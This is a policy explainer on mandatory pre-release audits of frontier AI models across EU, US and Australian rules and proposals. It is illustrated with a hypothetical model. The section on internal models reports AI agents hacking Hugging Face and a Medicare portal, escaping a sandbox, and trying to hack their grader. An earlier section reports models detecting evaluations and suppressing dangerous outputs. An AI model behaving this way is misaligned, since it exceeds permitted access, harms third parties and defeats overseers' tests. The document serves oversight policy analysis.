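# Mandatory Pre-Deployment Audits of Frontier AI Models and International Reciprocity

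## What a pre-deployment audit is and what the law requires today

A pre-deployment audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an independent check that the developer must complete before releasing the model to outside users. The auditor examines the developer's safety claims, models and practices against a stated standard. Proposals for such audits concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The worry is that such a model might, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, or might itself carry out a cyberattack with no human in charge. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and in November 2026 Australia announced plans for one. None of the laws passed so far makes an independent check a condition of release.

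### The terms, applied to one model

Suppose a company in California has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell access to it in the United States, Germany and Australia. Training took 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the company had $2 billion in revenue last year. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute and revenue to decide whom to regulate, and Heron exceeds all the thresholds that follow. California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations and reserve their main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25, and its officials can also designate a smaller model, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank.

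Before the release, the company will want to know whether Heron can find and exploit security flaws in other people's software. Its staff give the model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit is broader, and the auditor is independent of the developer. The auditor may run evaluations, but may also read internal records and check whether the company followed its own safety procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, defines auditing as based on deep access to non-public information. It includes how a company secures its systems, uses its models internally and makes safety decisions. The proposal also sets out four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings.

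People use the word "audit" loosely for both activities, but the two can miss different problems. Heron might fail every hacking task while the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) on a badly protected server, where a thief could copy them. An evaluation of the model would miss that. Conversely, the company might have excellent procedures, confirmed in a signed report, while Heron has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

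A pre-deployment audit takes place before a model is released, so the law has to define release. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for research or evaluation does not count. Heron's developer could therefore give the model to an auditor, or use it inside the company for months, without deploying it.

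An audit may come with blocking power, the legal authority to stop or reverse a release because of what the auditor found. Without that power, a bad report can embarrass the developer or lead to a fine, but it can't keep Heron from going on sale.

The last two terms matter because Heron has three markets. If the United States, the EU and Australia had a mutual recognition agreement for AI audits, each would accept audits done in the others, so one audit in California would also count in Germany and Australia. Under reliance, a looser arrangement, the Australian regulator would use the American report's findings but make the final decision itself, and could still ask for another test or reject Heron.

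### Three practical concerns

There may be too few auditors to keep up with the number of new models. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). When Illinois legislators debated their audit duty, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply addressed whether competent firms exist, but it is harder to know whether they could check every new model in the weeks before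 its release, which the Illinois bill did not require.

If the United States insists on inspecting every foreign frontier model before Americans can use it, other governments, both allied and non-allied, may claim the same right over Heron, including access to its weights and the company's internal records. American officials who favour audits at home might be much less supportive if foreign governments sent inspectors to California.

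The developer may also have to repeat the audit in every market. According to Mondaq's account, the American state laws already reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based. If Germany, Australia and the United States each required a pre-release audit and none accepted the others' results, Heron would go through much the same hacking tests three times, each for a different auditor with its own deadline, and the company could not sell it everywhere until the slowest auditor had finished.

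### The rules in December 2026

The existing rules differ in whom they cover and in how much they leave to the developer.

| Rule | Who or what must be checked | By whom | Before or after release | Can anyone block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model, above 10^25 operations or by designation | The developer; the Commission may run its own evaluation | Developer's duties run throughout; no Commission clearance before release | Yes: the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
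| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The model | An outside evaluator, with two exceptions | Before release | No separate power |
| California SB 53 | The model's risks, above 10^26 operations | The developer, which discloses any use of outsiders | No outside check at either time | No |
| California SB 813 (from January 2027) | AI systems and models of developers that volunteer | Independent verification organisations | No duty at either time | No |
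| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The model's risks, above 10^26 operations | The developer, which discloses any use of outsiders | No outside check at either time | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The company's compliance, if revenue exceeds $500 million | An independent third party | Yearly, whatever the release date | No, but fines |
| Australia's planned AI Standards | Frontier companies and their models | The AI Safety Institute | Undecided | Undecided; penalties for refusing checks |

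### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are disclosure laws. A developer must publish a safety framework, assess its models for catastrophic risks and state whether third parties took part, but it need not involve any. The first version of the New York bill required developers to use third parties, but after fierce opposition the signed text did not. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill reached the governor. CSIS sees this history as evidence that such provisions are fragile once industry objects.

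There is a serious case for requiring only disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to thin evidence, since the state may entrench bad rules if it acts too early and may fail to prevent harm if it acts too late. California lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report also concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment, which suggests that the state's reliance on companies to manage and disclose risks is further along than its ability to verify what they claim.

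SB 813 partly fills the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing of his bill, describes a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. Independent verification organisations must meet certain requirements under the framework, including having appropriate expertise. Heron's developer could hire one of these organisations before release but would not have to.

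### The company audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

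From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. In a report signed by a named lead auditor, the auditor says whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

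All of this concerns the company, and the act does not require the auditor to test Heron itself. The main standard is the developer's own safety framework. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the capability thresholds at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets the developer set those thresholds. A company that chose undemanding thresholds and observed them could get a clean report. The audit still has some value, because the auditor would catch a company that promised to test for bioweapons knowledge and then skipped the test, but the auditor would not necessarily object that the test was too easy.

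The audit also does not have to come before a release. If the company puts Heron on sale in March 2028 and the auditor arrives in November, customers will already have used the model for eight months. At or before release, the developer must provide a transparency report that summarizes its own risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played. Illinois does impose one condition in advance. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement is a form of registration that covers matters such as the developer's identity, offices and major owners, and a developer can file it without any outsider having looked at the model.

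If a developer breaks the rules, only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties, which CBS News reports can reach $3 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

### Model tests in the European Union

The EU AI Act focuses more on the model. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most powerful ones, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The EU's compute threshold is also lower than the American one. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, so on those estimates the EU threshold covers about six times as many models. But providers can do the evaluation internally. CSIS points out that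 the act treats third-party evaluation as valuable but optional.

A stronger commitment appears in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they will meet the act's broadly worded duties. Signatories agree to include outside evaluators in their risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market. Of all the arrangements in force, this comes closest to an independent check before release. A signatory may go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find adequate experts. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators would allow releases to go ahead without outside evaluation rather than delay them.

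The provision still caused heated argument. Industry complained that it went beyond the act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the duties on these models. According to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026), it can run its own evaluations, appoint independent experts, demand access to source code, weights and internal systems, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the act also lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This amounts to a power to block models, which no American state has, but it takes effect only if the Commission decides to use it. Heron's developer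 does not need a certificate from the Commission before it starts selling in Germany.

Mills reports that researchers at OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have found that frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them and can suppress dangerous outputs during the test. A good result may therefore reflect the test conditions more than the model's usual behavior. This is a reason to also examine the company's records, such as those showing how the model behaved during training and internal use.

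### Australia's plans

Australia may combine the two kinds of check. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate "Australian AI Standards" for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, and a new regulator could penalise a company that refused them, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports.

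The announcement came without a draft bill, a start date or a threshold for coverage. In October the government aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year and expected it to pass in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays ABC News. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling Australia "the first mover in this space", which seems overstated given the EU's head start.

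A duty to allow evaluation does not specify when it must happen, and the incident behind the plan suggests that a check at release could come too late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without permission, and the company did not tell the government until September. UA.News reports that the models involved were experimental and still in training, so a pre-deployment audit would have examined them only after the breach, if at all.

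According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee has since proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. The committee's final report also suggests that developers training abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Its 46 recommendations do not change the law, but if parliament adopted this one, outsiders would monitor both the company and the model before any release, which none of the current statutes requires.

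### Congress and the state audit laws

Federal law could also change the American state rules. Federal testing before release is voluntary, and Congress has been considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would determine how much states can regulate AI developers. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party audits. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and allow more protective state laws to remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

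Her new version would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia attacked a three-year preemption clause in what *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) calls the proposed Frontier AI Act, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by then, and Illinois's audit requirement was thirteen months from taking effect.

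## How a pre-release check works, and which models it covers

Heron's developer can release the model in the United States today without any outside check. Between June and November 2026, AI companies, a think tank and two members of Congress proposed ways to change this. All the proposals target a small number of very capable models, but they differ on who should do the testing and whether a bad result should stop a release.

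OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, test the most capable ones before release and recommend fixes. Anthropic (2026), in a framework from the same month, proposes that developers hire independent evaluators and that a government agency be able to act on the findings. In July, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body funded mostly by the industry in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting by either CAISI or licensed private auditors. The most recent proposal is the American AI Security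 Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would assign the reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic surveillance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

| Design | Who checks | Which models | Time allowed | Can a bad result stop a release? | If the reviewer is late |
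|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI | The most capable; no figure given | A deadline in statute | No | The developer may release |
| Anthropic | An independent evaluator, then a government agency | Above 10^25 operations, from large companies | Regular reviews, whatever the release date | Yes, under several possible arrangements | A missing evaluation counts against the developer |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body | Those above set benchmark scores | Up to 30 days | Not at first; later a model would have to pass | No rule |
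| Sexton | CAISI or licensed private auditors | By training volume and capability | No figure given | Yes | No rule |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | For regulations to define | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Generally yes | The developer may release |
| Present US practice | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Up to 30 days | No | No effect |

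### Trigger and submission

A developer first has to know whether the rule covers its model. Anthropic's framework applies to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Heron's developer meets both conditions. A company decides how large a training run will be before starting it, so the developer would know months ahead that the rule applies and could book an evaluator in time.

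Hassabis would count a model as frontier if it passed thresholds on benchmarks that the standards body chose and regularly updated. This gets closer to what people are worried about, since a small model that is very good at hacking would qualify. But nobody knows a model's scores until someone has tested it, so the developer may learn only shortly before the planned release that the model needs a review.

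Under the American AI Security Act, the developer would then give the NSA access to Heron, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. An early version may lack the safeguards that customers will get, but submitting a nearly finished one leaves little time to fix problems. OpenAI wants CAISI to assess both the model's abilities and its safeguards, which suggests testing a late version.

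The proposals also differ on when the duty begins. Anthropic would require independent evaluation within six months of the law's enactment. OpenAI would make CAISI's evaluation mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, so Congress could postpone the requirement indefinitely by underfunding CAISI.

### Access and tests

An auditor who can only send Heron questions and read its answers will miss a lot. Anthropic's framework would give the evaluator access to the developer's most capable models, unredacted copies of the developer's latest risk report and system cards (documents describing a model's tests and limits), and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator could not copy or disclose trade secrets but could otherwise publish its concerns, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review.

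Evaluators have much weaker rights at present. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator who upsets a company may not get the next model. The paper proposes multi-year agreements that tie a company's funding commitments to its promise of access, so that the company can't quietly withdraw either.

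An examiner testing whether Heron could help build a nuclear or biological weapon may also need classified information to judge its answers. OpenAI therefore asks for CAISI to have access to classified computing systems. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

Suppose the auditor gives Heron 100 hacking tasks. Heron completes 60 with its safeguards off, but only 3 with them on, because it refuses most of the requests. The decision-maker needs both numbers. The lower one is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer could do with Heron, as long as nobody finds a way around the safeguards. The higher one is a better guide to what someone could do with stolen weights.

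Small samples add to the difficulty. If Heron fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Nguyen and colleagues complain that evaluators often don't report this uncertainty. Hassabis worries about developers training their models to do well on known tests, and wants the standards body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies.

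AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are even harder to examine. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent may book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so the auditor has to read the whole record of its steps.

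### Report and decision

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. Anthropic proposes that the evaluator publish its own review, stating whether the developer's redactions were justified and whether the evaluator disagrees with the developer's main claims. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the company sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

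The designs differ most over what happens after the evaluation. OpenAI would let CAISI recommend changes but not approve or block a release. If CAISI found that Heron could break into hospital networks and advised a delay, the developer could publish the finding, explain why it disagreed and start selling the model. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised evaluation. Heron would have had one, so the ban as written would not apply to it, even after a bad result.

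Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants testing and auditing to be compulsory, and release "blocked or reversed" when a model fails to meet high safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his position as support for an aviation-style regulator for AI, with power to block releases from the first day.

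The framework his company published is more cautious than that. It sets out a range of enforcement options and says governments could begin with a lighter one. In the main version, an agency may act on any of four grounds: the developer has not completed or published the required documents and evaluations, the evaluator was not independent or qualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

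Anthropic's framework also does not require an evaluator to examine each model before release. The evaluator reviews the developer's most recent risk report, which the developer must publish at least every six months. The developer must publish a system card when it releases a substantially more capable model, but it writes the card itself. As in Illinois, Heron could therefore be on sale for months before its first independent review. This is more like regular aircraft inspection, with a power to ground the fleet, than certification before the first flight.

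Sexton wants a plain rule that a model that fails its review stays off the market. He finds that neither of two congressional proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. The FRONTIER Act does require a private auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The American AI Security Act comes closer to what Sexton wants, because release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

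Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews, then require models to pass them to enter the US market once the tests had proved "effective and robust". He does not say who would make that judgment, or by when. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but called for a precise roadmap to a mandatory system.

### When the reviewer misses the deadline

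OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act both include deemed approval, a rule that lets a release go ahead if the reviewer is late. Suppose the developer submits Heron to the NSA on 1 March. The agency has until 31 March, or until 30 April if it uses the extension. If it has not finished the review by then, the developer may release Heron. OpenAI would apply the same rule when CAISI runs short of staff, hardware or time.

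Without such a rule, a government could block models simply by failing to hire enough examiners, and a company would have no decision to challenge. A fixed date also lets the developer plan. But reviews are most likely to run late when examiners are overloaded or a model does something they have not seen before. In the second case, deemed approval would release the models that most needed more time. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has a similar weakness, because it excuses developers from outside evaluation if they cannot find adequate evaluators.

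A developer could also benefit from answering slowly. If it took three weeks to answer the NSA's questions about Heron, the agency would have barely a week left. A carefully written statute would start the review period only when the file was complete and pause it whenever the developer owed an answer. It could also allow a limited release to a few vetted customers if the examiners hadn't finished by the deadline.

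### Appeal and release

If an agency can block a model, developers need a way to appeal, and the rules for appeals determine which side is hurt by delay. If the agency can ban Heron directly, the model stays off sale until the developer wins in court. If the agency has to sue first, which is one of Anthropic's options, Heron stays on sale until the agency wins. Anthropic also suggests emergency orders that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. Sexton similarly wants decisions to be time-bound and reversible where possible.

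Release may happen in stages. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first. If Heron can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations, early access gives the operators some time to repair them before attackers get the same tool.

### What the United States does now

CAISI tests models before release under agreements with individual companies. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public reporting or include every frontier developer. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft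 and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026.

On 2 June, President Donald Trump added a second route with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

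Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials therefore cannot use the order to make the voluntary review compulsory. Congress could still make it compulsory by passing a law.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies completed the detailed framework by their August deadline. The White House decided not to publish it and still had not by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most public knowledge of its contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with limits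 on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

The threshold is secret too. The government shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Next Web argues that secret benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview together amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. The order does not penalize developers who stay out, so "gate" may be too strong a word for the review itself. But in June the government used export controls to force the temporary suspension of two Anthropic models, and a developer might reasonably conclude that refusing a voluntary review would be unwise.

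Later changes have made CAISI's role less clear. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In September Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, but did not say how the government would monitor them.

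If Heron's developer volunteered today, the NSA could test the model's hacking ability for 30 days, and the company could then release the model regardless of the results. The order defines the benchmark by cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses might not reach the threshold.

### Estimating training compute

A "universal" rule is universal only for the models above its threshold. Where that threshold is a number of operations, people commonly estimate a model's training compute with a short formula:

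training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often parts of words. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Suppose Heron has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 operations, 30 times Anthropic's threshold of 10^25.

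Suppose the company also trains a smaller model, Wren, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24, which is 10% below the threshold. If the company trained Wren largely on Heron's answers, which is called distillation, Wren could gain much of Heron's skill without being counted on its own.

If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time, trained on 30 trillion tokens, also comes to 9 × 10^24. Wrongly using the full trillion would give a figure 20 times higher. The formula describes the main training run, so a law has to say whether later rounds of training count towards the total. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less compute over time and says a threshold based on capability may then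 make sense.

Its test of company size narrows coverage further. A rival whose model was as large as Heron would be exempt if it had $300 million in AI revenue and $700 million in research spending. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the thresholds cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. The size test spares start-ups the expense of a check, but the harm a model could do does not depend on its maker's revenue.

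### Updated versions

Developers change models after release, and a full audit of every small change would be impractical. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation. The American AI Security Act would require one after "substantial modifications", which regulators would have to define in measurable terms.

Which earlier model a new version is compared with could matter more than the size of the threshold. Anthropic requires a new system card when a model is materially more capable than any the developer has already released. Suppose a law used that comparison to trigger audits and treated 10 more completed hacking tasks as material. Heron starts by completing 40 of 100 tasks, and six updates each add 5. No update completes 10 more tasks than the version before it, so Heron reaches 70 without another audit. If the law compared each version with the last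 one audited, the second update would trigger an audit.

A model can also become more dangerous without further training. The developer might connect Heron to a web browser, or relax a safeguard that annoyed customers. Anthropic's rule for system cards covers the second case, because it also applies when a developer releases a model under materially weaker safeguards. Outsiders may also find a way around safeguards that the auditor thought were sound. Hassabis would have developers work with the standards body to fix such critical flaws after release.

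Nguyen and colleagues conclude that certifying one model at one moment will not work for systems that keep changing. They would instead certify the developer's processes and its continuous monitoring. That is sensible for updates, but it makes the audit more like the company-level check in Illinois.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If Heron's developer published the weights, users could run copies on their own machines and train away the safeguards. TechCentral points out that no authority could then recall the model. A check before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for one that the company keeps on its own servers and can switch off.

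The August framework, by contrast, excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them once released, according to Axios. Some developers defend openness on security grounds. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. Security teams do benefit from models they can inspect and run themselves. But an auditor should weigh that benefit when assessing a model, and the argument for openness would be easier to accept for a given model if someone had tested it first.

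Hassabis would include open models in the checks. A small team could still download an approved model and retrain it for hacking. Thresholds like Anthropic's would not require anyone to check the retrained model, because the retraining would use far less than 10^25 operations and the team would have little revenue.

### Foreign models

A country usually reaches foreign developers by making the audit a condition of selling there. Hassabis says his framework could apply to frontier models from any country. Kahn suggests that strict American standards might become the global norm, much as many drug regulators rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration.

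This depends on the developer wanting American customers. TechCentral notes that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI to submit their models. If these companies publish their weights abroad, Americans can download them without a sale. The gap matters in practice because the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 is, according to Kahn, almost equal to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

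Governments can at least control which models they use themselves. Another of Gottheimer's bills, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. That would protect federal systems, but not a hospital attacked by someone who had downloaded one of those models. Kahn raises the further problem that a government could build a model for its own military and would then have no reason to seek permission to sell it in the United States.

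### Models still inside the company

AI models can also do harm before they are released. The research group METR reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. An audit timed to a release would have come too late to prevent this, as it would have for the breach of the Australian Medicare portal.

Kahn describes two cases similar to the Hugging Face one, both involving an unreleased OpenAI model. In the first, the model had instructions to post a result on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while working in a sandbox that cut it off from the wider internet. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the result. In the second, it tried to hack into the software grading its work so it could see other models' answers. OpenAI paused use of the model and developed new safeguards.

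Several proposals do cover models that a company has not released. OpenAI's would add periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations, covering highly capable internal deployments and the company's monitoring of them. Anthropic's would require developers to include internal models in their risk reports if those models are substantially riskier than the ones on sale. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply during development. These measures help, but an assessor who visits twice a year could easily miss an agent that escapes over a weekend. The embedded evaluators proposed by an Australian parliamentary committee would have a better chance of noticing.

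The audit can be dangerous too, since measuring a model's hacking ability means asking it to hack. An auditor who tested Heron with its safeguards off would be doing much what OpenAI was doing in July. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators with this kind of access to protect that access in proportion to the harm a leak or misuse could cause.

In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for such work. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses, should build ways to stop the agents quickly, and should assess the risks before a training run or evaluation begins. The check comes at the right time, but each organisation's own leadership decides whether to go ahead.

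### Capture by companies or politicians

Critics of Hassabis's plan fear that a body funded by the industry will be too lenient with it. Kahn reports several complaints of this kind about FINRA. For example, FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk brokerages, while the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it worked from public records.

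Nguyen and colleagues draw a comparison with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Hassabis proposes a board with a majority of independent members, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But FINRA already has more public governors than industry ones, and Nguyen and colleagues say concerns persist about public members drifting towards other interests. They would have neutral funders pay for writing the standards, let companies pay for shared testing tools, and have separate public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations.

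Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the most generous evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. This seems more promising than changing the board, because an evaluator gains nothing by pleasing a developer that can't influence its next assignment, but it requires several qualified evaluators.

Government reviewers pose different risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors and leaving the final decision with the agencies. Sexton fears that the White House could use power over releases to favour some companies and punish others.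 He notes that private auditors might be less exposed to politics, but the laboratories would be paying them. Anthropic's answer is to limit the agency to listed violations, require it to treat equally capable models alike and let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court.

### Cost and delay

Part of the cost objection is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Amodei concedes this, and says it is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws when the risks were less definite. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. That is a good reason to test for specific dangers such as cyberattacks, but it doesn't show that anyone knows where to set the pass mark. Nguyen and colleagues say that there is no settled science of frontier assessment and that early results deserve only provisional confidence. A regulator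 who blocked Heron on such evidence should at least have to review the decision soon.

Delay also costs money. Sexton points out that companies release frontier models on a timescale of months, whereas an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. If Heron's developer expected $1.2 billion in sales over the model's first year, a 30-day review would postpone about $100 million of them, and a 60-day review about $200 million. The company might lose some of those delayed sales to competitors, but not all.

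These sums also affect enforcement. A former FINRA enforcement chief told Kahn's readers that some large brokerages see an occasional multimillion-dollar fine as cheaper than compliance. If the penalty for skipping a mandatory review were $3 million, the amount Illinois can charge for a violation, Heron's developer would have a strong financial reason to skip the review. Anthropic proposes penalties that grow with global revenue and repeated violations, which would reduce that incentive.

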